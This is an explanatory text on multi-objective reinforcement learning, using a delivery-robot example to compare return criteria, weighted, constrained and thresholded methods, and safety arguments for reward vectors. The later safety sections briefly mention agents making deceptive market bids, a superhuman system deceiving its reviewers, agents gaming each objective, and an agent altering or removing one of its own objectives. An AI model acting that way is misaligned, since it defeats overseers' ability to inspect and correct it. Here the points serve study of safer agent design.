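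*Scalarised expected return* (SER) is the utility of the average return, so the company averages the totals over many shifts and then applies $u$. *Expected scalarised return* (ESR) is the average utility of the return, so the company applies $u$ to each shift's total and then averages the results. The *return of scalarised rewards* (RSR) applies $u$ at every step and adds up the utilities. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) named RSR in *It's a matter of timescale* and note that ordinary reinforcement learning with one reward already works this way.

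The three criteria agree if $u$ is a weighted sum, $u(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x}$, because a weighted sum can move inside both the expectation and the sum over steps:

$$\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \mathbf{r}_t\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{w} \cdot \sum_t \gamma^t \mathbf{r}_t\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t (\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{r}_t)\right]$$

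From left to right, these are SER, ESR and RSR.

They differ if the company judges the robot by the district with fewer parcels, so that $u$ is the smaller of the two numbers. The table shows the results of this rule for the four policies and for the coin toss between A and C.

| Policy | Average total | SER | ESR | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: north only | (10, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C: south only | (0, 10) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
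| B: four in each district | (4, 4) | 4 | **4** | 0 |
| D: shared lockers | (3, 3) | 3 | 3 | **3** |
| Coin toss between A and C | (5, 5) | **5** | 0 | 0 |

Under SER the coin toss is best, with a score of 5. No mixture of the four policies can beat it, because none of them delivers more than ten parcels in total and the smaller of two averages is at most half their sum. Under ESR the coin toss scores 0, because each day one district gets no parcels, and B is best with 4. Under RSR B also scores 0, because each of its steps serves a single district and so the smaller number is always 0. D scores 0.5 at each of its six steps and is best with 3, although B delivers more parcels in both districts.

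RSR works badly here because nobody needs both districts to receive a parcel in the same step. RSR suits harm that happens all at once. Mertens and colleagues give the example of car collisions, where the risk of injury rises steeply with the force of an impact, but a series of gentle bumps doesn't add up to one violent crash. A penalty for the robot's collisions should therefore depend on the force of each collision separately.

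The choice between SER and ESR depends on whether users care about the average over many runs or the result of each run. The coin toss works well for the two districts if they share an annual subsidy and look only at yearly totals, but badly if residents need something every day. Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance*, describe a power plant with a limit on emissions. SER is appropriate if the limit covers the whole year, because a clean day can offset a dirty one. ESR is appropriate if the plant pays a fine for each day over the limit.

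The same disagreement arises under rules other than the smaller-district rule. *AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) takes the logarithm of the product of the two returns, a standard way of rewarding balance. In its two-step example, the best policy under SER is an even mixture of two extreme actions, and the product of the mixture's average returns is 25. The compromise action, which is best under ESR, gives a product of 16, and either extreme action alone gives only 9.

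ESR does not always favour the safer option either. Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues compare two lotteries using the utility $x_1^2 + x_2^2$, which favours extreme values. The first gives (4, 3) or (2, 3) with equal probability. The second gives (1, 3) with probability 0.9 and (10, 2) with probability 0.1. The safer first lottery scores higher under SER, by 18 to 12.02, because SER averages the rewards before applying the utility, which reduces the effect of the rare large reward. ESR applies the utility first, so the riskier lottery scores higher, by 19.4 to 19.

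### What averages leave out

The table of solution sets assumes SER, so using it under ESR can be a mistake. If the company allows coin tosses, the mixture of A and C dominates B on average parcels, and a planner who keeps only the policies with the best averages discards B. But B is the best policy if the company wants both districts served every day.

Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues therefore compare whole distributions of returns. Under their definition of *ESR dominance*, one policy dominates another if, for every possible total, its return is at least as likely as the other's to Pareto-dominate that total, and for some total it is more likely to. B always Pareto-dominates (3, 3), which the coin toss never does, but the coin toss Pareto-dominates (9, 0) half the time, which B never does. Neither policy ESR-dominates the other, so the planner keeps both.

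They also give a version of the test based on cumulative probabilities, the chances that both totals fall at or below given levels. This version can fail for companies that care about balance. Suppose on some quiet days one policy delivers a single parcel, in the north or the south with equal probability, and another is equally likely to deliver one parcel in each district or none at all. The first policy never has both totals at zero, while the second does half the time, and their cumulative probabilities are equal at every other level. The test therefore discards the second policy. But a company that scores each day by the smaller of the two totals always gets 0 on these days from the first policy and an average of 0.5 from the second.

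Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues' proof for two objectives explicitly assumes that having more of one objective never makes an extra unit of the other more valuable. This excludes the smaller-district rule, under which an extra north parcel has value only if the south has already received more parcels than the north.

### Remembering what the robot has earned

Under ESR, the right action can depend on rewards the robot has already collected. Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, show this with an example that also applies to the robot. Suppose the robot delivers four parcels in the morning, all in the north or all in the south, depending on which van reached the depot first. It then returns to the depot and can deliver four more in either district. The company again counts the smaller of the two districts'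 totals.

A robot that remembers the morning goes to the other district and finishes every shift with a utility of 4. If its state records only that it is in the depot at noon, it cannot tell the two mornings apart. Any policy, even a random one, then sends it to the wrong district half the time and averages a utility of 2.

This is also why Q-learning doesn't work here without changes. It adds the reward received now to the value of what follows, but utilities under ESR don't add up this way. Four north parcels alone have a utility of 0, and so do four south parcels alone, but together they have a utility of 4. If $\mathbf{R}^-$ is the total so far and $\mathbf{R}^+$ is the total still to come, the robot has to maximise $\mathbb{E}[u(\mathbf{R}^- + \mathbf{R}^+)]$, and it can't do so by maximising $\mathbb{E}[u(\mathbf{R}^+)]$ alone.

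The standard solution is to add $\mathbf{R}^-$ to the state. Kim and colleagues also add the time step, and reward each action with the change in utility it brings, as Bowling and colleagues did for whole histories. An ordinary algorithm for scalar rewards can then maximise ESR. This enlarges the state space. If the robot delivers at most ten parcels in a shift, there are 66 possible pairs of totals, so each original state may split into as many as 66. If rewards can take any value, there are generally infinitely many possible totals.

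Under SER, the value of an action depends on the rest of the policy. For example, whether another north shift helps depends on how often the robot already goes north. Adding the current shift's total to the state doesn't supply that information, so a planner has to adjust the probabilities of all actions together.

The running total also creates a practical problem that Vamplew and Foale say earlier work had overlooked. A robot normally doesn't need rewards after training, but one whose policy depends on past rewards has to keep receiving them. This is easy if the rewards are parcel counts, but harder if they were calculated in training using motion-capture cameras or variables that exist only inside a simulator.

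Vamplew and Foale suggest training a model to predict the rewards. But in the two-van example, a model that doesn't know which van came first will predict the average morning, (2, 2), which never happens. A robot that relies on this prediction averages 2 again. Suppose the robot could also choose, at the start of the shift, a route that always delivers (3, 3). With real counts it should choose the vans and get 4, but with predicted counts it should choose the new route and get 3. Vamplew and Foale therefore recommend training the policy on predicted rewards from the start if real rewards won't be available after deployment.

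Some robots don't need the extra memory. Policy B involves no randomness, so a robot following it can choose each action from the time step alone. The extra memory is also unnecessary if every reward arrives at the end of an episode, because there is no earlier reward to remember.

### Harm on several timescales at once

Mertens and colleagues argue that one problem can require all three criteria, and give the example of workers who handle toxic substances. A large dose can injure someone in a day, smaller doses can add up to an injury over a month, and low average exposure can do damage over years. An employer should want to prevent all three.

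In the simulation, three workers with skill levels of 0.75, 0.60 and 0.20 share three tasks with toxicities of 70, 25 and 10. Each worker does one task a day for an episode of 30 days. The daily dose is the task's toxicity multiplied by one minus the worker's skill, plus random noise. For example, the most skilled worker receives about 17.5 on the most toxic task, and the least skilled about 56. Each worker gets a daily score between 0 and 1 that falls steeply around a dose of 25, and a monthly score that falls steeply around a total of 400. The daily utility is the sum of the three daily scores, and the monthly utility is the sum of the three monthly scores. RSR used the daily utility, while ESR and SER used the monthly one.

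Mertens and colleagues used a different learning algorithm for each criterion and ran each algorithm with three random seeds. The ESR policy rotated the workers and kept everyone's monthly dose near 400. The SER policy rotated the two more skilled workers through the safer tasks and, in the paper's word, sacrificed the third. The RSR policy mostly matched tasks to skill and gave the most toxic task to the most skilled worker. For the combined objective, Mertens and colleagues multiplied the three utilities and used an evolutionary search, which tries many variations of a policy and moves towards the ones that score well. The resulting policy gave the most toxic task to the least skilled worker even more often than the SER policy did.

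Mertens and colleagues call the experiment an illustrative proof of concept. It shows that different training set-ups led to different rotas, but not that the criteria caused the differences, because the algorithms differed too. Their formulas give a reason to doubt that the criteria did. If all three workers receive exactly 400 in a month, each scores 0.5 and the monthly utility is 1.5. If the least skilled worker always does the most toxic task, the other two score almost 1 each and the utility, ignoring noise, is about 1.98. Since ESR used this utility function, the rotation that the ESR algorithm learned was apparently far from the best policy under ESR.

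The combined result has a similar problem. Mertens and colleagues take the sacrifice as a clear sign that the problem is too hard and that the employer needs more staff or better protection. But without the noise, a fixed rota that matches tasks to skill scores about 10.9 on their combined objective, while one that always gives the least skilled worker the most toxic task scores about 7.9. The search may have missed better policies. The employer may still need more staff, since the skill-matched rota gives the most skilled worker about 525 a month, well over 400.

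The sacrifice may also have a simpler cause than the mix of timescales. Both utility functions add up the workers' scores, so two very safe workers can make up for one who is badly poisoned. An employer who wants everyone to be safe could use the lowest of the three scores instead.

Mertens and colleagues say that the field has not yet optimised for several timescales at once. Kim and colleagues had already gone part of the way two months earlier, with an objective of the form

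$$G(\mathbb{E}[F(\mathbf{R})])$$

where $\mathbf{R}$ is the total for one episode, $F$ applies one or more utility functions to it, and $G$ combines the averages. If $F$ leaves the totals unchanged, this is SER. If $G$ only adds, it is ESR. With both nonlinear, the objective covers single episodes and long-run averages together, and an employer can bring in daily harm by adding the daily utility to the reward vector as another component.

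The toxicity objective therefore fits their formula, but not the algorithm they built for it, which learns from a fixed set of recorded data and requires a concave $G$. Concave means roughly that further gains never become more valuable as the averages rise. The monthly score does not meet this requirement, because a small reduction in dose changes the score very little when a worker's average is far above 400, and much more when the average is close to 400.

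## Weights, limits and priority orders among objectives

Once the company has a reward vector, it must tell the learning algorithm how to trade one objective against another. It could specify how many delivered parcels offset one collision. It could set a limit on collisions and ask for as many parcels as possible within that limit. Or it could put safety first and use the number of parcels only to choose between routes that are safe enough. Each instruction needs a different training procedure.

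### Training on a weighted sum

To train on a weighted sum, the designer picks a weight for each objective. After every step, the program multiplies each reward by its weight and adds the results. With weights of 0.6 for north parcels and 0.4 for south parcels, a north delivery earns 0.6. Q-learning or a policy-gradient method then treats the sum like any other scalar reward.

The program can also keep the reward as a vector. It then estimates a vector of action values $\mathbf{Q}(s, a)$, with one entry per objective, and picks the action with the highest $\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{Q}(s, a)$. With fixed weights, this leads to the same policy as summing the weighted rewards first, but an engineer can see how many parcels the robot is expected to deliver in each district.

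It is often hard to predict what a change in the weights will do. With the policies worth (10, 0) and (0, 10) from the ten-step shift, raising the north weight from 0.49 to 0.51 moves the robot from spending every shift in the south to spending every shift in the north. Raising it further, up to 1, has no effect. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley report a similar difficulty in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*. In their work on agents that should avoid side effects, they found that tuning a single-objective agent to a safe policy was, on some problems, much harder and slower than tuning a multi-objective agent.

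The search for good weights also grows quickly with the number of objectives. If an engineer tries weights in steps of 0.1 that add up to 1, there are 11 combinations for two objectives, 66 for three and 3,003 for six, and each one needs its own training run.

### One network for every set of weights

A single neural network can replace the separate training runs for each set of weights if it takes the weights as an input along with the state. It returns a vector of values for each action. During training, the program draws new weights for each episode. Afterwards, the company enters this month's weights and gets a policy for them.

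The simplest way to train such a network uses one set of weights at a time. To update the estimate for weights $\mathbf{w}$, the program looks at the next state, finds the action that is best according to the network's estimates for $\mathbf{w}$, and uses that action's value vector in the target. In 2019, Yang, Sun and Narasimhan, in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, proposed *envelope Q-learning*, which also searches the estimates for other weights:

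$$\mathbf{y} = \mathbf{r} + \gamma\, \mathbf{Q}(s', a^{\star}, \mathbf{w}^{\star}), \qquad (a^{\star}, \mathbf{w}^{\star}) = \arg\max_{a',\, \mathbf{w}'} \; \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{Q}(s', a', \mathbf{w}')$$

Suppose the robot is training with weights of (0.6, 0.4) and has just left the depot, with a reward of (0, 0). At the next junction, the network's best estimate for these weights is (3, 3), which is worth 3. But in earlier episodes with weights of (0.9, 0.1), the robot found a northern route with a value of (10, 0), which is worth 6 under the present weights. With a discount factor of 0.9, the simpler update has a target of (2.7, 2.7), while the envelope update has a target of (9, 0). With the envelope update, the robot doesn't have to rediscover the northern route for every set of weights that favours it.

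Yang and colleagues proved that repeating the exact version of this update converges to estimates with the best possible utility for every set of weights. Their neural network implementation only approximates the exact update, because it searches a random sample of weights instead of all of them. Taking a maximum over more estimates also makes it more likely that the chosen one is too high, although Yang and colleagues reduce this error with a standard variant of Q-learning.

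The network is hard to train directly because a small change in the objective weights can make a quite different policy optimal. Yang and colleagues therefore start with a loss that measures the squared distance between the predicted vector and the target $\mathbf{y}$, which teaches the network to predict totals that some policy could achieve. They then shift gradually to a loss that compares only the weighted sums, which pushes the predictions towards higher utility. They also reuse each recorded step with many sets of weights, since the weights do not affect where an action leads or what reward vector it earns.

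They compared this method with the simpler update in four environments, with five training runs each. In the first two they measured coverage, a score of up to 1 that combines the share of the agent's solutions that are optimal with the share of the optimal solutions the agent finds.

| Environment | Objectives | Measure | Simpler update | Envelope update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure, a submarine on a grid | Treasure, time | Coverage | 0.989 | 0.994 |
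| A tree with fruit on 64 branches | Six nutrients | Coverage | 0.914 | 0.987 |
| Restaurant booking by dialogue | Success, brevity | Average utility | 2.38 | 2.65 |
| *Super Mario Bros.* | Progress, time, deaths, coins, enemies | Average utility | 162.7 | 321.2 |

The differences in the last three rows are statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The result for *Super Mario Bros.* is the largest, but it varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of about 147 for the envelope method.

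Every fruit in the fruit tree is the best choice for some set of weights, so a tree with 32 fruits has 32 optimal solutions. Both methods were close to optimal with 32 fruits and clearly worse with 128, although the envelope method remained better. An older method that computes which weights to train on next could not run on the tree, because the geometric calculations become intractable with more than three objectives.

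Yang and colleagues also considered a user who can score the result but can't state any weights. The program keeps the trained network fixed and searches for the weights whose policy earns the highest scores. This takes far fewer trials than training a new policy, but it works only if the user's scores are close to a weighted sum of the objectives.

### Different scales and conflicting gradients

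Weights are hard to interpret when the objectives have different units. The standard reward for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, is 1.5 times its forward velocity, plus 0.001 times a term for its effort, plus a bonus for not falling. Speed doesn't necessarily matter 1,500 times as much as effort, even though its weight is 1,500 times as large, because the two quantities have different ranges.

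A common remedy is to rescale each objective so that it runs from 0 to 1 before applying the weights. However, the rescaling itself then sets the rate of exchange. Suppose the known policies deliver between 0 and 10 parcels and cause between 0 and 2 collisions. With equal weights after rescaling, one collision costs as much as five parcels. If the engineer deletes the most dangerous policy and the range for collisions shrinks to between 0 and 1, one collision costs as much as ten parcels, although nobody has changed their mind about collisions. (The same problem arises in GRPO, a training method for language models that rescales rewards within a group of answers.)

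Scale also matters when several objectives train the same network. For each objective, a policy-gradient method computes a *gradient*, the direction in which to change the network's parameters to improve that objective fastest. Suppose the network has two parameters, and the gradient is (6, 2) for parcels and (−1, 1) for safety. The sum is (5, 3). We can estimate how a small step in this direction affects safety by multiplying the entries of the sum by the matching entries of the safety gradient and adding the results, which gives $5 \times (-1) + 3 \times 1 = -2$. The result is negative, so the step makes safety worse even though the sum includes the safety gradient.

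*Gradient surgery* removes from each gradient the part that points against the other. In this example, the parcel gradient becomes (4, 4) and the safety gradient becomes (−0.4, 1.2). Their sum, (3.6, 5.2), improves both objectives. But where any gain in parcels reduces safety, the two gradients point in opposite directions and the surgery removes both completely. Training then stops, possibly at a trade-off the company would never have chosen.

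### Limits and their multipliers

The company may find it easier to set a limit than a weight. In a constrained Markov decision process, the agent maximises one return while keeping another above a minimum:

$$\max_{\pi} V^{\pi}_{\text{speed}} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V^{\pi}_{\text{safety}} \geq 0$$

In the earlier example, the fast policy is worth (10, −1) in speed and safety, and the careful one is worth (0, 1). If average safety must be at least 0, the best plan is an even mixture of the two, worth (5, 0), because using the fast policy more often would violate the limit.

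Engineers often replace the limit with a fixed penalty by adding a weighted safety term to the reward. The table shows the score of each choice under this combined reward.

| Weight on safety | Fast policy | Careful policy | Even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | **6** | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | **5** | **5** | **5** |
| 6 | 4 | **6** | 5 |

No fixed penalty weight singles out the policy that the company wants. Below a weight of 5, the fast policy has the highest total and the robot breaks the limit. Above 5, the careful policy has the highest total and the robot has no speed. At exactly 5, all the policies tie, so an agent that maximises the total has no reason to prefer the even mixture to going fast every day.

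A *Lagrangian* method adjusts the weight during training instead. It uses the function

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = V^{\pi}_{\text{speed}} + \lambda \left( V^{\pi}_{\text{safety}} - d \right)$$

where $d$ is the limit, here 0, and the weight $\lambda$ is called the *multiplier*. The program alternates between two steps. It improves the policy for the present multiplier, using any ordinary algorithm for scalar rewards. Then it measures average safety and changes the multiplier:

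$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda + \eta \left( d - V^{\pi}_{\text{safety}} \right)\right)$$

The multiplier rises when the policy breaks the limit and falls when the policy is safer than it needs to be. The step size $\eta$ sets how fast the multiplier changes.

Suppose $\lambda$ starts at 0, $\eta$ is 2, and each policy step finds the best policy for the current $\lambda$. The robot goes fast and has a safety score of −1, so $\lambda$ rises to 2. The fast policy is still best at 2 and 4, so $\lambda$ rises to 6. There the careful policy is best, with a safety score of 1, so $\lambda$ drops back to 4. After that, $\lambda$ alternates between 4 and 6 as the robot alternates between fast and careful. The robot's average behavior over many rounds approaches the even mixture.

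But the latest policy is always one of the two pure policies, so an engineer who stops training and installs it gets a robot that either breaks the limit every day or never gets anywhere. To get the even mixture, the engineer has to keep both policies and choose one at random each morning. The swings can be smaller if the policy already acts at random and changes in small steps, but the engineer still has to check that they have died down.

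The method works less well if the company rules out coin tosses. Suppose there is also a policy worth (1, 0), which meets the limit every day. It is then the best policy the company can use, but the multiplier never leads to it, because at every weight it scores 1 and one of the other two policies scores at least 5.

A limit has a practical advantage over a weight because it does not depend on the scale of the other objective. If the company measures speed in metres instead of kilometres, the same policies still meet the safety limit, and the multiplier adapts. The multiplier also measures the trade-off between safety and speed. A value of 5 means that lowering the safety limit slightly, from 0 to −0.1, would raise the best average speed by about 0.5.

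But the multiplier responds only after the robot has broken the limit, which happened in each of the first three rounds above. If safety means not hitting people, those rounds have to take place in a simulator. A company that uses an average limit also has to accept a rule that violates the independence axiom, as discussed earlier.

### Priorities with thresholds

A strict priority order is rarely useful by itself, because the robot would give up any number of parcels for the smallest gain in safety. *Thresholded lexicographic ordering* changes this by treating all sufficiently safe options as equally safe. The designer ranks the objectives and sets a threshold $t_i$ for each one except the last. The program then caps each estimated value at its threshold:

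$$\min\left(Q_i(s, a),\; t_i\right)$$

Thresholded lexicographic ordering puts the objectives in order of priority and caps the value of each one except the last. It compares actions by their capped value for the first objective and moves on to the next objective only if there is a tie.

For example, suppose the robot can take a main road (expected safety score −1, 10 parcels), a canal path (0.2, 6 parcels) or back lanes (1, 2 parcels). With a safety threshold of 0, any safety score above 0 counts as 0, so the capped scores are −1, 0 and 0. The canal path and the back lanes tie on safety, and the robot takes the canal path because it delivers more parcels. If the company raises the threshold to 0.5, the capped scores are −1, 0.2 and 0.5. The robot then takes the back lanes, because no number of parcels can make up for a shortfall in safety.

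Unlike a limit on the average, this rule compares single actions and never mixes them, so if the only policies are worth (10, −1) and (0, 1), it always picks the careful one. It also applies the threshold separately in every state, so a reckless morning isn't acceptable just because most other mornings are careful.

An early version could overestimate the values because it ran ordinary Q-learning on each objective separately, as if the robot would choose its next action for that objective alone. Suppose a junction leads to one road worth −1 in safety and 10 parcels, and another worth 1 in safety and 2 parcels. The separate updates assign the junction the best of each, 1 in safety and 10 parcels, although no road offers both.

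*gTLO* (Dornheim, 2022) corrects this by considering only next actions that meet the safety threshold when it updates the estimate for parcels, so the junction is worth 1 in safety and 2 parcels. If no action meets the threshold, the program uses the one that the priority rule would choose. The network also takes the thresholds as input, just as Yang's network takes weights, so one training run covers many thresholds.

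Dornheim tested gTLO on a version of Deep Sea Treasure with ten optimal trade-offs, most of which no weighted sum can select. Over ten runs, gTLO found 98 per cent of them on average. A network trained on weighted sums found 20 per cent, the two at the ends. An earlier thresholded method, which trained separately for each threshold, found 66 per cent, even though its thresholds were set using advance knowledge of the optimal trade-offs. Training one network for all thresholds probably saved time too. gTLO first found all ten after 61,000 steps on average, while a variant that trained a separate network for each threshold needed about 142,000. That variant also used the older update, which treats each objective separately, so sharing a network may not account for the whole difference.

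The second test simulated deep drawing, in which a stamp presses a sheet of steel into a cup. Five times during the process, the agent chooses how hard to clamp the sheet. It aims for even wall thickness and low material use. Friction varies between sheets. gTLO covered the whole range of trade-offs, while the weighted-sum network again found only those near the two ends, even when Dornheim trained it for four times as many episodes. This result matters more than the grid result because a manufacturer would probably want a compromise from the middle of the range.

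Dornheim's method requires episodes that end, and any reward with a threshold has to arrive on the last step. Suppose the company wants at least five north parcels delivered per shift. By noon the robot has delivered four and is likely to deliver three more. The rule compares only those three with the threshold of five, so it predicts failure even though the robot is on course for seven. Adding the total so far to the state would fix this, but Vamplew and Foale showed in 2026 that the robot would then still need to receive its rewards after deployment. Dornheim also tested the method only on problems with two objectives.

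### Performance in unfamiliar environments

All of these tests used the same environment for training and evaluation, apart from changes in friction, but the company's robot will meet snow, roadworks and unfamiliar streets. *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* reports a 2025 test of eight multi-objective algorithms in six families of environments. The researchers changed features such as gravity, friction or the layout of a maze after every training episode, then evaluated each agent in a range of settings.

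They scored each agent's whole set of policies. The score is based on the *hypervolume*, which is the area (or volume, with more than two objectives) of outcomes that at least one of the policies matches or beats. Objectives with large values dominate this measure, so the researchers first rescaled every objective. They then divided by the hypervolume of the best known policies for that environment, most of which came from specialist agents trained there. A score of 1 means the general agent matches the specialists.

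The best algorithm scored 0.66 on landing a spacecraft, 0.56 on Hopper, 0.41 on a simulated humanoid, 0.37 on a maze with lava, 0.28 on a running robot and 0.07 on *Super Mario Bros.* On a *Super Mario Bros.* stage left out of training, all agents scored close to zero. Envelope Q-learning averaged 0.18 on the spacecraft and 0.02 on the maze. These are baseline results, since the researchers did not adapt the algorithms to changing environments and had limited computing time for tuning, but they show that the methods were far from ready for a robot that works in many towns.

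One cause is specific to multiple objectives. Several of the algorithms keep an archive of their best policies and delete any that another policy dominates. In a changing environment, a policy that scores (3, 3) in deep snow may be the best possible there, but the algorithm deletes it because another policy scored (8, 8) in sunshine, so the archive fills up with policies for easy conditions.

The researchers also compared the multi-objective agents with a scalar agent on the scalar agent's own reward. In Hopper, several multi-objective agents outscored the scalar agent by a wide margin in all six test environments. The best multi-objective policy on a normal floor leaned forward to go faster, while the best one on a slippery floor gave more priority to keeping its body upright. The scalar agent had learned one way of moving for all floors and fell on the harder ones.

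This comparison favours the multi-objective agents in two ways. The researchers chose these agents' best policy in each environment after seeing the results, whereas a company would need some way to know which weights suit the current floor. The scalar agent was given as many attempts, but they all came from the same policy. The multi-objective agents also received a separate reward for body height, which the scalar reward leaves out. The result supports training a varied set of policies, but it doesn't show that vector rewards would help if both agents had the same information and had to commit to one policy.

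### The argument that separate objectives are safer

Several researchers recommend reward vectors for safety reasons. Vamplew and colleagues point out that the pebble-collecting agent described by Silver and his co-authors resembles the paperclip maximiser, a well-known warning about an imagined superintelligent machine. Told to make paperclips, the machine enslaves humanity and uses up every available resource to make more. The pebble collector's reward also includes no condition for stopping.

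They first argue that designers can add objectives for whatever the main one leaves out, such as preventing harm to people, obeying the law or following ethical norms. In one example, software agents trade home-generated electricity on behalf of households. An agent rewarded only for low bills might learn to manipulate the market with deceptive bids. A separate objective for honest trading would discourage this.

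Their other arguments are about what people can do once the agent is running. An agent that estimates each objective separately can explain a choice by describing the trade-off, for example that going left takes a few seconds longer but halves the risk of a collision. An agent trained only on the objectives' total can report only that going left had the higher value. If an agent with separate estimates is unsure which trade-off people would want, it can ask someone or shut down. As an example, Vamplew and colleagues imagine a parrot loose in an automated factory, where the system recognises an animal but has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production.

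People can also review what the agent did and correct it. If the robot passes too close to pedestrians, the company can choose another policy from the set without retraining. If the estimates of risk were wrong, it can train the robot further, and if nobody had thought of wheelchair users, it can add an objective for them. The company could also make these corrections with a scalar reward, but even the first would require retraining.

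Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that human oversight might not work for a superhuman system, which could deceive its reviewers or reason in ways they can't follow. They think such oversight is still better than none.

### Impact penalties and loss-averse rules

Separate safety objectives are most developed in work on *low-impact* agents, which have a main task and a second objective to change as little as possible of everything unrelated to that task. *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, by Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert, lists several proposed measures of impact, such as how far the world departs from its default course, or whether the agent can still undo what it has done.

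The robot's impact might be the number of bins and bicycles it leaves out of place at the end of a shift. Suppose one policy delivers 10 parcels and displaces 6 objects, another delivers 4 and displaces 3, and a third stays in the depot. With a penalty of $c$ for each object, the second policy scores $4 - 3c$. It beats the first only if $c$ is more than 2, and it beats staying in the depot only if $c$ is less than about 1.33, so no penalty makes it the best of the three. If impact is instead a separate objective with a limit of three objects, the robot chooses the second policy because it delivers the most parcels within that limit. This helps to explain why tuning a single penalty can take so long.

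The penalty is appealing mainly because it covers harms that nobody listed in advance. But making a delivery also changes the world, so someone has to specify which changes are part of the task.

A threshold is also rather blunt, since the robot ignores every improvement beyond it. Smith and colleagues prefer a rule that gives losses more weight than gains. They pass the value of each objective through a function that rises more and more slowly for gains and falls exponentially for losses, and then add up the results. One function with this shape is

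$$f(x) = \begin{cases} \ln(1 + x) & \text{if } x \geq 0 \\ 1 - e^{-x} & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}$$

A shift that gains 10 in parcels and loses 2 in safety scores $2.40 - 6.39 = -3.99$, so the robot prefers a shift that gains 2 and loses nothing, which scores 1.10. If the loss in safety is only 0.5, the first shift scores 1.75 and the robot prefers it. The robot accepts small losses for large gains, but refuses large losses that it would have accepted if it simply added up gains and losses.

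Smith and colleagues say that an agent with a rule of this kind learned faster on a toy problem called BreakableBottles than one that had to reach a safety threshold before attending to performance. They also say the rule was safer in some circumstances. This evidence is limited because it comes from toy problems and their own summary of the results.

The rule is also very sensitive to scale. If the engineer measures safety in units a tenth of the size, the loss of 0.5 becomes 5 and scores about −147, so the robot refuses the shift it accepted before. Smith and colleagues list this calibration problem as unsolved, along with the choice of a zero point that separates gains from losses. They also warn of decision paralysis. If staying in the depot scores zero on every objective, each added objective is another possible source of large losses, and with enough of them the robot may never leave.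 They suggest that this could be a good time for the robot to ask a person.

### Who chooses the rule, and whether the agent can game it

A commenter on Smith and colleagues' post objected that if the agent turns the vector into one number and maximises it, this is ordinary reinforcement learning with a more complicated objective. Smith replied that in their method the agent combines the objectives when it chooses an action, not when it learns. Smith is right about the algorithm, but how safely the robot behaves still depends on the formula someone chooses for combining the objectives. If the company undervalues pedestrians in a utility function, the robot will endanger them just as it would with a badly chosen scalar reward.

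The same commenter noted that separate values have two advantages over a single number, however complicated its formula: people can inspect each value, and they can change the formula while the agent is running. These are also the strongest parts of Vamplew and colleagues' case. They make mistakes easier to find and correct, provided that somebody looks and that the mistake isn't so serious that even one would be unacceptable.

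In their post on aligned AGI, Vamplew and colleagues accept that multi-objective methods generally need more computation than scalar ones, and that the difference grows with the number of objectives. Smith and colleagues add that the objectives can combine in exponentially more ways as their number grows, so the agent's behaviour may become harder to predict. A manager can see the available trade-offs between two objectives on a chart, but it is unclear how anyone would view them for twenty.

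A more serious objection is that an agent can game each component separately. Smith and colleagues hope that each objective will act as a safeguard against the others, so that an objective for human autonomy would stop an agent from making people happy by locking them up in comfort. This works only if one measure registers the harm that another misses. Giving collisions their own entry in the vector doesn't help the bumper switch detect a cyclist who swerves, and the parcel count doesn't register him either. Smith and colleagues also raise the possibility that an agent with strongly conflicting objectives could gain by altering or removing one of them.

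Developers often train language models on scores from *reward models*, which are programs that predict how people would rate a text. They may add up the scores from several reward models that each judge a different quality. Past a certain point, training that raises a predicted score makes the text worse. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz and colleagues (2023) found that, with several reward models, where these points lie depends on how strongly the scores are correlated. An engineer who finds the safe range for each reward model separately may therefore get the wrong answer for the combination.

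They responded by setting limits instead of fixed weights. Each reward model gets a threshold at the point where its score stops being a good guide, and Lagrange multipliers adjust its weight during training to keep the score from passing it. This improved the text's quality on their evaluation measure. If the robot learned from predicted ratings for punctuality and politeness, the same method would stop it from pursuing a higher politeness score once customers no longer noticed a difference. But the company would still need ratings from real customers to find that point.

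## Splitting one reward into parts that are learned separately

Once the company has fixed its prices, it can add everything up into one reward and still train separate learners on the pieces. In an *additive decomposition*, the designer writes the reward as a sum of components:

$$r = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_n$$

Each learner receives one component, such as the 10 for a north parcel or the −100 for a collision, and estimates action values for that component alone.

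For any fixed policy $\pi$, the values of the components add up to the value of the whole reward:

$$Q^{\pi}(s, a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \sum_k r_{k,t}\right] = \sum_k \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_{k,t}\right] = \sum_k Q_k^{\pi}(s, a)$$

The expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values, even if the components affect each other, as when a trip north leaves less time for the south. Suppose a route is expected to earn 20 from north parcels and 12 from south parcels, use 7 units of electricity, and carry a 1 per cent risk of a collision, which gives an expected penalty of 1. Without discounting, its value is $20 + 12 - 7 - 1 = 24$.

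### Why split a reward whose total stays the same

One component of the reward often depends on far fewer facts than the total does. Suppose the robot can be in 100 places and each of 20 lockers may or may not be waiting for a parcel, which makes about 105 million combinations. A learner that predicts the reward from a single locker can use just the robot's position and that locker's status. That is 200 combinations per learner, or 4,000 for all 20.

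Separate learners can also use different scales, so that a collision penalty of 100 doesn't hide the effect of an electricity cost of 1. As with reward vectors, an engineer can inspect the parts to see why the robot chose a route.

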